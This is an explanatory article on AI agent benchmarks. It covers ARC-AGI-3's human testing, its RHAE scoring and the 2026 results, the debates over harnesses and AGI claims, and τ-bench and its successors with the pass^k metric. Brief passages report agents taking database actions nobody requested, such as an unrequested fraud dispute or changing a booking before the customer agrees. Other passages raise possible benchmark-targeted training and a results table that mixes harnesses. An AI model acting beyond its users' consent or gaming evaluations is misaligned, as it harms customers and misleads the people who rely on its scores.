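ARC Prize recruited members of the public in San Francisco to test whether people could solve the games. The technical paper reports 486 participants, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate environments, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants. Participants attended 90-minute sessions and received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved. They got one attempt per game, with a prompt to wrap up after 20 minutes and a hard stop after 30. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes. ARC Prize discarded the sessions of a few people who rushed through the games without really trying.

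About ten people attempted each candidate game. A game qualified only if at least two of them independently completed every level. ARC Prize revised or dropped the games that did not qualify.

As with ARC-AGI-2, the claim that the benchmark is "100% solvable by humans" is based on this selection. It doesn't mean that most people can beat every game, or even that most attempts succeed. ARC Prize's figures for the public games add up to 342 attempts, of which 145 (42%) solved the whole game. All ten players solved r11l, but only 2 of 14 solved bp35.

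The launch announcement misleadingly compared "Humans score 100%" with a score of 0.26% for frontier AI. The human figure is the share of games that at least one member of a small panel could finish, after ARC Prize had removed the games that nobody could, whereas the AI figure measures how efficiently a single system played all of them.

### How the score works

The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), compares the agent's action count on each level with a human baseline. Since April 2026, that baseline has been the upper median action count among first-time players who completed the level, which is the third-lowest count when there are four or five such players.

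If the baseline for level i is hᵢ actions and the agent takes aᵢ, the level score is

Sᵢ = min(1.15, (hᵢ / aᵢ)²)

A level the agent doesn't complete scores zero. For an environment with n levels, of which the agent completes the first k, the environment score is

E = min[(1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n), (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)]

The second term is an average in which each level counts in proportion to its number. The first is a cap, equal to the weighted share of levels completed. The total score is the plain average over all m environments:

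T = (E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₘ) / m

The technical paper is inconsistent about the maximum score for a level. Its text gives 115%, but its formula applies the 1.15 limit before squaring, which would allow a score of about 1.32. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* states that a level can earn at most 1.15, so the limit must apply after squaring. Banwait and Zeng and colleagues also write the formula this way. An agent reaches the limit by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline.

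The paper also sets n, the number of levels in a game, at 5, but elsewhere requires at least six levels per game. The scoring documentation uses a five-level game only as an example. The actual value of n varies by game, and the public games have six to ten levels each, 183 in total.

For a worked example, take a five-level game in which the agent completes four levels.

| Level and weight | Human actions ÷ agent actions | Level score | Weight × score |
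|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | not completed | 0 | 0 |

The weights add up to 15, so the weighted average is (1 + 0.5 + 1.92 + 1)/15, or 29.5%. The cap of 10/15, or 66.7%, doesn't affect this score. It matters only for an agent that beats the baseline, because very fast play on the first four levels could otherwise make up for part of the missing fifth level.

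Squaring lowers this agent's score by about 13 percentage points, from the 42.7% that the unsquared ratios would give. ARC Prize squares the ratio because it considers half credit too generous for an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person. Squaring also favours agents that master some levels over agents that are mediocre on all of them. On two levels of equal weight, an agent with ratios of 1 and 0 would score 50% and one with 0.5 on both would score 25%, whereas both would score 50% without squaring.

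The weights reduce the value of the tutorial levels, which an agent may pass by luck. In a seven-level game such as ls20, the first level is worth 1/28 of the score and the last 1/4.

The scoring counts only actions taken in the game. The technical paper presents the action count as a stand-in for several resources, including data, time, computing power and risk. It works well for data and risk, because every action yields an observation and may do damage. In terms of Chollet's definition of intelligence, the count measures experience. It is a poor measure of computing power, because an agent may reason at any length or simulate thousands of moves before making one. Banwait points out that this favours agents that compute heavily between moves.

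### The cut-off at five times the human count

Official runs stop when an agent has used five times the human baseline on a level. ARC Prize introduced this limit to save money, as a full evaluation of a leading model can cost tens of thousands of dollars. It argues that the effect on scores is negligible, because an agent that needed more than five times the human count would have earned less than 4% of the credit for that level anyway. (One consequence is that ARC Prize's stock example, an agent that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 and scores 1%, could not occur in an official run.)

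The argument ignores the later levels, which the cut-off stops the agent from playing. In a five-level game, an agent might need six times the human action count on level 2, while it works out the rules, and then match people on levels 3 to 5. It would score 87% without the cut-off but only 6.7% with it, because it would get credit for level 1 alone. Such agents may well exist. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), ARC Prize observed that once a leading model understands a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

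### Disputes over the human baseline

The baseline was stricter at launch. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, it was the performance of the second-best of ten first-time players, and no level could score above 100%. Critics objected that the second-best of ten does not represent an ordinary person, and that an agent playing as well as people typically do would score well below 100%.

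On 14 April 2026, ARC Prize changed the baseline from the second-best player to the median player and raised the limit on a level score from 1 to 1.15 (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, 2026). If five people complete a level in 20, 25, 30, 40 and 60 actions, the old baseline is 25 actions and the new one is 30. An agent that takes 50 actions therefore now scores 36% on the level instead of 25%.

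ARC Prize changed the baseline partly because, in at least one game, an unlucky early choice made without enough information could put the lowest action count out of reach. It raised the limit because a player could beat the baseline easily on every level but one and still fall short of 100%. In a five-level game, an agent that earns 1.15 on the first four levels can now take about 20% more actions than the baseline on the fifth and still get full marks. ARC Prize put the overall effect of the two changes at about half a percentage point, so they had little bearing on the low scores at launch, when every leading model was below 1%.

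The forum writer momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, objects that under the new rules the baseline still comes only from people who completed the level. On a hard level, the baseline may be the median of two or three unusually good players, which also makes it noisy. From ARC Prize's graphs, momom2 estimates that an average person would score between 40% and 80%.

This estimate is rough, but ARC Prize's own data are consistent with it. Thirteen people played ls20. Six finished all seven levels, two reached the end of level 5, and the other five completed two levels at most. Even if all thirteen had matched or beaten the baseline on every level they completed, the cap would have limited their average score to about 56%. An agent that scores 60% on such a game therefore does better than the average participant.

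ARC Prize replies that the participants were ordinary members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and that a score of 100% is meant to represent competent first-time play. That is a reasonable target, but it differs from average human performance, and the phrase "human baseline" makes it easy to confuse the two.

momom2 also argues that squaring, together with the extra weight on hard levels, makes RHAE informative only for agents that are already close to human efficiency. The arithmetic supports this. An agent that improves from ten times the human action count to five times has halved its waste, but its level score rises only from 1% to 4%. ARC Prize accepts that cost because it wants brute-force search to score close to zero, and it notes that the formula derives from an established measure in robot navigation, which likewise combines success with the length of the path.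 Anyone who wants to follow progress among weak agents can count completed levels instead.

### Disputes over the prompt and the number grid

Critics also complain that the official prompt is too bare and that models get no tools. According to The Decoder, Chollet responds that a general intelligence should be able to face any new task by itself. If ordinary people can solve the games without instructions, he sees no reason AGI should need a hand-crafted prompt. The prompt also omits the fact that extra actions lower the score, but ARC Prize gave its human participants the same prompt, so the omission puts models at no special disadvantage.

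Giving models the grid as numbers is harder to defend. People see a picture, while a model that receives 4,096 numbers has to reconstruct the picture first. Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20 in several forms. With the raw numbers, it used 200 to 300 actions and never finished. With an image of the same grid, it finished in 12 to 24 actions, and in 6 when it also had a description of the layout and could run Python. Banwait tried each form only once, so the exact figures mean little, but the gap between the raw numbers and the image is very large.

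ARC Prize argues that perception is not what holds models back, because some of them solved games through the existing interface once researchers had supplied a suitable harness. But this evidence is weakened by the fact that the harness let the model run code on its history of frames. The frames are given as numbers, and code can recover shapes from them that the model might not recognise unaided. Stronger evidence came in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, without any code tools. The games are evidently playable through the bare interface, although it may still have lowered earlier models' scores considerably.

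## ARC-AGI-3: results from March to December 2026

In March 2026, no leading model scored above 1% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games. Less than six months later, in September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the provider adapter, which lets a model keep its private reasoning from one move to the next. Researchers disagree about how much of the rise reflects better adaptation. The harness explains part of it, and by the summer developers had also had months to train models on similar games.

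### The official scores

*ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 led at launch with 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40%, GPT-5.4 at 0.20% and Grok 4.20 at 0.10%. Claude Opus 4.8 later raised the record to 1.5%. By then, ARC Prize had reworded the standard prompt to explicitly invite models to carry notes forward, according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, so the earliest scores may be slightly low by comparison.

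The first large jumps in score came in July. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% about two weeks later. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that there was time to test only one reasoning setting, "High", so 30.2% may not be the highest score the model could reach.

All scores in this table are from the semi-private set.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
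|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider adapter |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | Probably provider adapter |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | Probably provider adapter |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% | Probably provider adapter |
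| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.0% | Probably provider adapter |

The October and November figures come from ARC Prize's results list, which does not name the harness. GPT-6's listed score of 99.95% fits its result with the provider adapter, not 62.7%, so the other scores close to 100% probably come from the provider adapter too. The GPT-6.2 entry covers two versions, Astra and Sol. Because no game can contribute more than 100%, an average of 100% means GPT-6.2 finished every level of all 55 games and was at least as efficient overall as the human baseline in each game.

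ARC-AGI-3 still separates weaker models from stronger ones. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and 2.6%. The harness may explain some of that gap if ARC Prize tested these models without a provider adapter.

### What went wrong in 160 replays

ARC Prize records every move of a run and any reasoning the model returns, so researchers can look for where an attempt went wrong. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays and reasoning traces from the public games. Staff wrote down a winning strategy for each game, had AI coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. On the semi-private set, GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 0.18%, both with the standard harness.

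Most often, a model identified what an action did but never turned the observation into a rule it could plan with. In the game cd82, the player has to rotate a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a target picture. Opus 4.7 had identified by step 4 that one key rotated the container, and by step 6 it had seen another key apply the paint. It never combined these observations, and it scored zero.

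Models also mistook the games for ones in their training data, such as Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban. GPT-5.5 mistook ls20, the maze in which the player carries a symbol to a matching target, for the bat-and-ball game Breakout. It identified the whole game from a resemblance in one corner of the screen, then used its actions to test moves that made sense only in Breakout.

Winning a level did not always help a model on later levels, because it could win with a wrong theory of the game. Opus 4.7 finished level 1 of ka59 in 37 actions using the false theory that a click teleported its character. Level 1 could be won this way, but level 2 required the player to match shapes and push them. The model kept acting on a later version of its theory, that clicking each target would fill it, and never recovered.

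The two models failed in different ways. In ar25, a game about mirrored movement, Opus 4.7 recognised the reflection almost at once and cleared the first level. GPT-5.5 also named the mirror effect but kept returning to other ideas, including Pong and the Tower of Hanoi, without settling on any. According to ARC Prize, Opus compressed its observations into a confident but wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 struggled to compress them at all.

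This diagnosis has two limitations. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the default tests, so ARC Prize had to analyse the model in a separate mode that prompts it to describe its thinking. The standard harness also deleted a model's private reasoning after every move. A model that has no record of why it chose a theory is likely to keep reconsidering it, so part of GPT-5.5's indecision may have come from the harness.

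### Notes in symbols

Opus 5 and Astra got further partly by writing better notes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports ARC Prize as saying that Opus 5 translated games into algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections, which ARC Prize had not seen a model do before. Opus 5 also beat five public games that no model had beaten.

Astra went further and made up a shorthand for each game. In s5i5, where the player lengthens, shortens and rotates coloured mechanisms, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" in one note, a plan to lengthen the colour-8 mechanism to 3, retract the colour-10 one to 2, then shorten the colour-8 one to 1. Another note paired each operation with the coordinates of the control that performs it, so Astra could turn the plan directly into clicks. In wa30, it kept a turn counter and recorded its position,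 the direction it was facing and whether it was carrying anything.

ARC Prize calls this an improvised algebraic shorthand but does not go as far as calling it a programming language. Other models had done something similar, but less precisely. The notation is especially valuable with the standard harness, because by the next move the model has lost anything it left out of its notes. A vague note such as "the arms need adjusting" would force it to work out the plan again.

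### The dispute over the harness

In July, OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on a set of simple-looking ARC-AGI-3 games, even though it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to what the official harness removed between moves.

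On a typical turn in that harness, the model received the current frame and a record of earlier moves, reasoned privately, and replied with an action and perhaps a brief note. The harness carried out the action, kept the reply and discarded the private reasoning. On the next turn, the model could see what it had done but not the plans and inferences behind it, so it had to work out the game again.

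The harness also dropped the oldest messages from the history once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Each frame has 4,096 cells and takes at least one character per cell, so the history could hold at most 42 frames, fewer than many games take. A model could therefore lose what it had learned in the tutorial level unless it kept copying it into new notes.

OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarizes old messages instead of deleting them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public set rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. It thought less before each move because it no longer had to start again, and it followed more coherent strategies. It also solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first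 level with the official harness.

Press coverage set the 38.3% beside Opus 5's 30.2%, as in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The two figures are not comparable. OpenAI's comes from the 25 public games with its own harness, and Opus 5's comes from the 55 semi-private games with the official one. The difference between the sets matters a lot here. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private set. If the same ratio held with OpenAI's settings, 38.3% on the public set would correspond to about 22% on the semi-private set, which is below Opus 5. (The ratio might well change with the harness, so this is only a rough check.)

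The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize, in its official comparison, tested OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If it did, the supposedly neutral harness put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

Chollet responded that harnesses are not allowed if they were built to solve the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. General settings are acceptable if they were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer can use them. He acknowledged that this could make comparisons between providers less even, but considered that tolerable as long as the settings and cost are clearly reported. Retained reasoning and compaction are allowed under this rule, and ARC Prize has reported results under both conditions since September.

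Each row of this table gives Astra's scores on the semi-private set at one reasoning setting, with the cost of each run to the nearest $100.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
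| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

With the adapter, reasoning effort hardly affects the score. Even with reasoning switched off, Astra beats its own best result in the standard harness by 34 points. With the standard harness, switching reasoning off gives twice the score of the "low" setting. A plausible explanation is that a model without private reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. That would support OpenAI's diagnosis, although ARC Prize ran each setting only once and some of the difference may be chance. (All twelve runs also cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy.)

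ARC Prize defends the standard harness by arguing that it treats all providers alike and that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only its own notes. The first argument is sound for ranking models. The second is weaker, because the human participants weren't limited to notes and could remember on move 50 what they had been thinking on move 49. The provider adapter therefore matches the human test more closely for judging whether Astra can learn these games as people do, although researchers can't inspect the reasoning it carries forward.

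### Harnesses made for the games

ARC Prize excludes purpose-built harnesses from its official scores because a harness can contain its designer's solution. As an extreme example, it released a harness that replays recorded human moves and, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, scores 100% on the public games. A prompt full of strategy tips, or tools chosen by someone who has studied the games, also builds in the designer's solution, though less obviously.

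ARC Prize also concluded from an experiment that engineered harnesses do not carry over to unseen games. Before the launch, it paid researchers to build harnesses using only the games ls20, ft09 and vc33, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. A harness from Duke University lets the model run Python code on its history of frames. On a variant of the game tr87, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with this harness and 0% without it. On bp35, the model scored 0% either way.

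This conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The Duke team had not built its harness around tr87, so the 97.1% was a success on an unseen game. bp35 is a poor test of transfer because it is one of the hardest public games even for people. The results show that the harness transferred unevenly, and that the model could play at least one game on which its official score was zero.

The Duke team developed the approach further in *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a harness that writes every action, its result and a summary of the agent's plan to a text file. The file can grow to more than 100,000 lines, far too long for a context window, so the model searches it with ordinary commands or short programs, for example to find every moment when the score changed. The harness does not summarise the log, so no detail is lost. The instructions to the model are about 30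 lines long.

Other harnesses, including Schema, tell the model to write the game's rules as a program. The program predicts the next grid from the current grid and an action, and the model checks these predictions against recorded moves. WorldModeler, by Sergey Rodionov, works similarly but has a prompt of about 600 lines and two helper agents.

Fox and colleagues compared these designs on the 25 public games, with a limit of 500 actions per game. With GPT-5.5, PRO-LONG scored 41.2% and WorldModeler 45.1%, but WorldModeler used 5.8 times as many tokens. With Opus 4.6, PRO-LONG scored 42.4%. Without the log, the same coding agents scored 16 to 21 points lower, but still at least 20%. With the standard harness, both models had scored about 0.5% or less on the semi-private set. The sets differ, but the code tools and longer memory must account for much of a gap this large.

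The results also suggest that designers do not need to prescribe the program. Nobody tells the model to build a simulator in PRO-LONG, but Claude Fable 5 wrote one on level 7 of s5i5. It replayed its logged actions through the simulator, compared the predicted boards with the real ones and corrected a rule it had got wrong. Astra did the same when ARC Prize ran it in PRO-LONG. In tu93, a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added others for combat and moving patrols, and one to check its predictions. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) acknowledges that his earlier agent combined several ideas, so it was unclear which of them accounted for its performance.

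By the end of July, three harnesses on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* had self-reported scores of 99% or more on the public set, while the best official score was 30.2%. Rodionov's harness cost $400 for all 25 games. The developers could study the games beforehand. OpenClaw scored only 5.2% in May, even though ARC Prize had adapted this harness to the games and given it memory and code execution.

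The 2026 competition is a fairer test of whether such methods transfer, because entrants must run their systems offline on hidden games. ARC Prize reports that Tufa Labs won the first round, which ended on 30 June, with a system called The Duck. It uses Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters, which plays by writing and running Python. The

 model can view the board as an image or as text, and the system drops the oldest messages when the context window fills up. Tufa Labs found that hand-crafted tools made the model perform worse and that the gains came from images and better base models. The third-placed entry could generate several candidate moves and choose among them, but its best run had these features turned off.

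Tufa Labs' competition score was 72.56% in December. A system with a light harness can evidently do well on games its makers have never seen, contrary to what ARC Prize inferred from the Duke experiment in the spring.

### General ability or practice on similar games

Opus 5 was the first model to score well after ARC-AGI-3 had become public, and Anthropic had time to prepare for the format. The company has not explained the improvement. The Decoder describes how a developer could have targeted the benchmark without seeing any hidden game. Annotators could label useful moves and recoveries from mistakes in similar puzzles. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour, could then make the model better at exploring and discovering rules.

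The most direct evidence on whether training on similar games explains Opus 5's ARC-AGI-3 score comes from Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, whereas on ARC-AGI-3 it clearly led Anthropic's Fable models, which scored around 20%. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was also much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules of a Witness puzzle built from common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this the pattern one would expect from training on that genre of game, though Witness can't show what data Anthropic used.

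Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that a puzzle with familiar mechanics may not test novelty, and that one bad result on an unusual game could be a fluke. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite being far behind overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness, but much less than on ARC-AGI-3. He expects progress to resemble that in programming, where models first mastered a few popular benchmarks and then became more widely useful as researchers added harder cases.

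GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, about eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. That rise stands out among the results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which compares the two models on many other tests and shows uneven gains. Astra more than doubled Sol's score on AutomationBench, from 18.1% to 41.4%, but gained less than two points on the programming test DeepSWE. The two were nearly level on a broad index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, at 61.2 and 60.9.

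The scoring explains part of the contrast. RHAE penalizes wasted actions so heavily that a model scores close to 0% on a game it almost understands but can score close to 100% on one it fully understands. A moderate improvement in working out rules could therefore raise scores on many games from near 0% to near 100% within one generation of models.

The hidden games also limit how much practice on the public ones can help, because the two sets share few mechanics. Astra must therefore have inferred most of the hidden games' rules while playing, and its notes record it doing so. The most likely explanation is that developers trained models, deliberately or not, to explore unfamiliar games, and that this skill carries over well to similar games but less well beyond them. In April, ARC Prize said its official scores should describe systems that nobody had specially prepared for ARC-AGI-3, but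 it cannot verify this for a model whose training data is secret.

### Human parity and the claim of AGI

With the provider adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had predicted that AI systems would continue to need more actions than people, even on games they could solve.

The baseline excludes people who got stuck on a level. OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. If the semi-private games are similar, a score of 99.9% is far above ordinary human performance. Kamradt's phrase "human parity" may therefore understate the result in action counts, but it does not account for cost. Astra's best run cost about $342 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its participants about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

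OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. Its results table lists Astra at 99.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% and Opus 5 at 30.2%, with a footnote disclosing that Astra ran with two changed settings. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that the table mixes harnesses and that the fair comparison with Sol's 7.8% is 62.7%. TNW also reports that a draft sent to journalists gave 98.6%. Both 98.6% and 99.9% appear in ARC Prize's table, at different reasoning settings, and OpenAI says it reports the highest score. Each setting was run only once, so the choice between the two scores matters little.

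The larger disagreement is over whether the score shows AGI. According to TNW, OpenAI treated it as grounds for declaring the era of AGI. Mike Knoop, who founded ARC Prize with Chollet, answered that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize called Astra a step change in capability and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. It had already said at the benchmark's launch that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI, because the test is narrow. The same action in the same state always has the same effect, each level has a definite end, and every game uses the same small grid, conditions that few jobs share.

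ARC Prize is now working out what its next benchmark, presumably ARC-AGI-4, should measure. In September it named two candidates: recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems, and open-ended innovation. Neither has a defined point at which the task is won, so a score based on how many moves a person needs to win would no longer work.

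## τ-bench and Gaia2: using tools while users and surroundings change

In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the agent isn't told the rules, and nothing changes until it acts. In τ-bench and Gaia2, the agent gets written instructions and documented tools, but it isn't the only one acting. A customer in τ-bench reveals a request gradually over a conversation. In Gaia2, messages arrive and deadlines pass on a simulated phone while the agent is still thinking.

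### A customer, a policy and a database

Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released *τ-bench* in June 2024 (Yao, Shinn et al., 2024). Each task is a conversation between two language models. One plays a customer and follows instructions that the other cannot see. The other is the agent under test, which has a policy document and tools for reading and changing a database. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

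In an invented airline task, the first model plays Mara, who booked an economy ticket five days ago without insurance and no longer wants to fly on Friday. Her instructions are to ask for a cancellation first. If the agent refuses, she will take the cheapest direct flight on Saturday if it costs at most $100 more, and pay with a gift card.

Mara starts by asking to cancel her reservation. The agent asks for her user ID, reservation number and reason, then calls one tool to look up her profile and another to look up the reservation. The policy allows an economy passenger to cancel within 24 hours of booking, if the airline has cancelled the flight, or if insurance covers the reason. Mara meets none of these conditions, so the agent has to refuse, even if she insists.

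She then asks about Saturday. Economy passengers may change flights if the origin and destination stay the same, so the agent searches for direct flights and finds two, which cost $40 and $90 more. It describes the cheaper change, asks how she wants to pay and waits for an explicit yes, which the policy requires before any change to the database. It then calls the tool that updates the reservation, giving the new flight number and the gift card's ID.

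When the conversation ends, the test software compares the database with the state the correct actions would have produced. Mara must have a seat on the $40 flight, and her gift card balance must be $40 lower. The agent fails if it gives in and cancels, books the $90 flight or charges the credit card in her profile. If the agent has to tell the customer something, such as a price, the software also searches the agent's messages for it.

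This check is easy to run and requires little judgment, though auditors later found that some of the answer keys were wrong. But it mostly doesn't measure how the agent behaved along the way. An agent that changed Mara's flight without waiting for her to agree would still pass, because the final database would be the same.

### Reliability over repeated attempts

An airline gets requests like Mara's every day, so it needs to know how consistently an agent handles them. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for this purpose. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. To estimate it, researchers run each task n times, where n is at least k, and count the successes c:

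pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the share of those choices in which every attempt succeeded. If an agent succeeds in 5 of 8 attempts at a task, the estimate of pass^2 for that task is C(5, 2) / C(8, 2) = 10/28, or 36%. Squaring 5/8 gives 39%, which is too high on average because squaring also pairs attempts with themselves.

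Two agents with the same average score can differ widely on this measure. An agent with a 60% chance of success on every task has a pass^8 of 0.6^8, or 1.7%. One that always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^8 of 60%. A company could give the second agent the tasks it solves and send the others to staff, but it could not divide the work this way with the first agent, which fails 40% of the time on every task.

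The similarly named pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, ranks the two agents the other way round. For k = 8, the first scores 99.9% and the second still scores 60%. It suits work in which someone can check several attempts and keep the best one, but is of little use when a single failed attempt can do harm, such as cancelling a customer's only booking.

The best agent in Yao and colleagues' original experiments, built on GPT-4o, solved about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 in retail was below 25%. It often gave a tool the wrong inputs or the customer the wrong information, and in other runs it broke a rule or handled only part of a request. Removing the policy document lowered its score by a few points in retail but by more than 20 in the airline tasks, presumably because common sense covers most of a shop's rules but not an airline's.

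### When the customer has tools too

Mara could only talk, but in technical support the customer often has to do part of the work. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the simulated customer has 30 tools of their own for operating a simulated phone.

For example, mobile data might fail because the phone is in airplane mode and the provider has not enabled roaming for that line. The agent can enable roaming, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode. The agent can't see the phone, so it has to ask the customer what the status bar shows. The customer's answer is based on the state of the simulated phone, so the model playing the customer is less likely to make things up.

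A program creates the tasks by combining individual faults. Each fault comes with code that creates it, the actions that repair it and a test of the repaired state. The combinations give 2,285 possible tasks, and the researchers selected 114 of them.

GPT-4.1 solved 74% of the retail tasks and 56% of the airline tasks, but only 34% of the telecom tasks. To find out how much of the difficulty came from guiding someone else, Barres and colleagues also ran the tasks without the customer, giving the agent both sets of tools. GPT-4.1 scored 18 percentage points higher in this setup, and o4-mini, a reasoning model, scored 25 points higher. Scores also fell as tasks needed more actions, with or without a customer. When there was a customer, scores were close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions.

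Scores rose sharply within a year. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, a collection of published scores, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%.

### The current version

In March 2026 Sierra's *τ³-Bench* corrected many of the older tasks and added a banking domain, τ-Banking, whose policy no longer fits in one short document. According to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, the agent has to search 698 documents, and each task draws on 18.6 of them on average. Some tools appear only in those documents, so the agent can't use them unless it finds the right page.

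GPT-5.2 led at launch with 25.5%. Even when Sierra gave it the documents it needed, it solved only about 40% of tasks, so most of the difficulty lay in applying the rules. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% with about half as many searches per task. Some models took all the correct actions but failed because they also took one nobody had asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute along with a card replacement.

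GPT-5.5's pass^4, the chance that it solves a task in four straight attempts, was 20.6%, up from 9.3% for GPT-5.2. If GPT-5.5 had the same 37.4% chance of success on every task, its pass^4 would be only 2%. It therefore solves some tasks much more reliably than its average score suggests, but its pass^4 is still just over half the 37.4% it would reach if it solved the same tasks every time.

As of 1 December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max leads Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. The firm runs its own tests, so these scores are not strictly comparable with Sierra's. τ-Banking still distinguishes between models that the telecom tasks can no longer separate.

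The same release added spoken conversations, in which the customer may interrupt, have an accent or call from a noisy café. *τ-Voice* reports that GPT-5 solved 85% of 278 tasks in text, while voice agents solved 31% to 51% with clean audio and 26% to 38% with realistic noise and interruptions. Many calls failed at the start because the agent misheard a letter in a name or email address and could not verify the customer's identity.

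### Whether a model can stand in for a customer

Barres and colleagues estimate that a simulated customer costs about 6 cents per task, and it can repeat a task as many times as pass^k requires. But people who checked conversations for the researchers found at least one error by the simulated customer in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of retail conversations and 16% of telecom conversations. Most errors were harmless, but in 13%, 12% and 6% of the conversations respectively, they made the task impossible, for example because the customer asked for something that contradicted their own goal.

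Errors like these lower pass^k more than they lower the average score. If the simulated customer ruins 12% of retail attempts at random, a flawless agent has a pass^8 of 0.88^8, or 36%. Some of the inconsistency that Yao and colleagues measured in 2024 may therefore have come from the simulated customer, though the 12% figure comes from a later simulator.

The customer's mistakes can also help the agent. Mara might mention the gift card and her $100 limit in her first message, so the agent wouldn't have to ask. *UserProxyBench* (2026) found that the customer had broken its instructions in nearly a quarter of successful runs on τ tasks.

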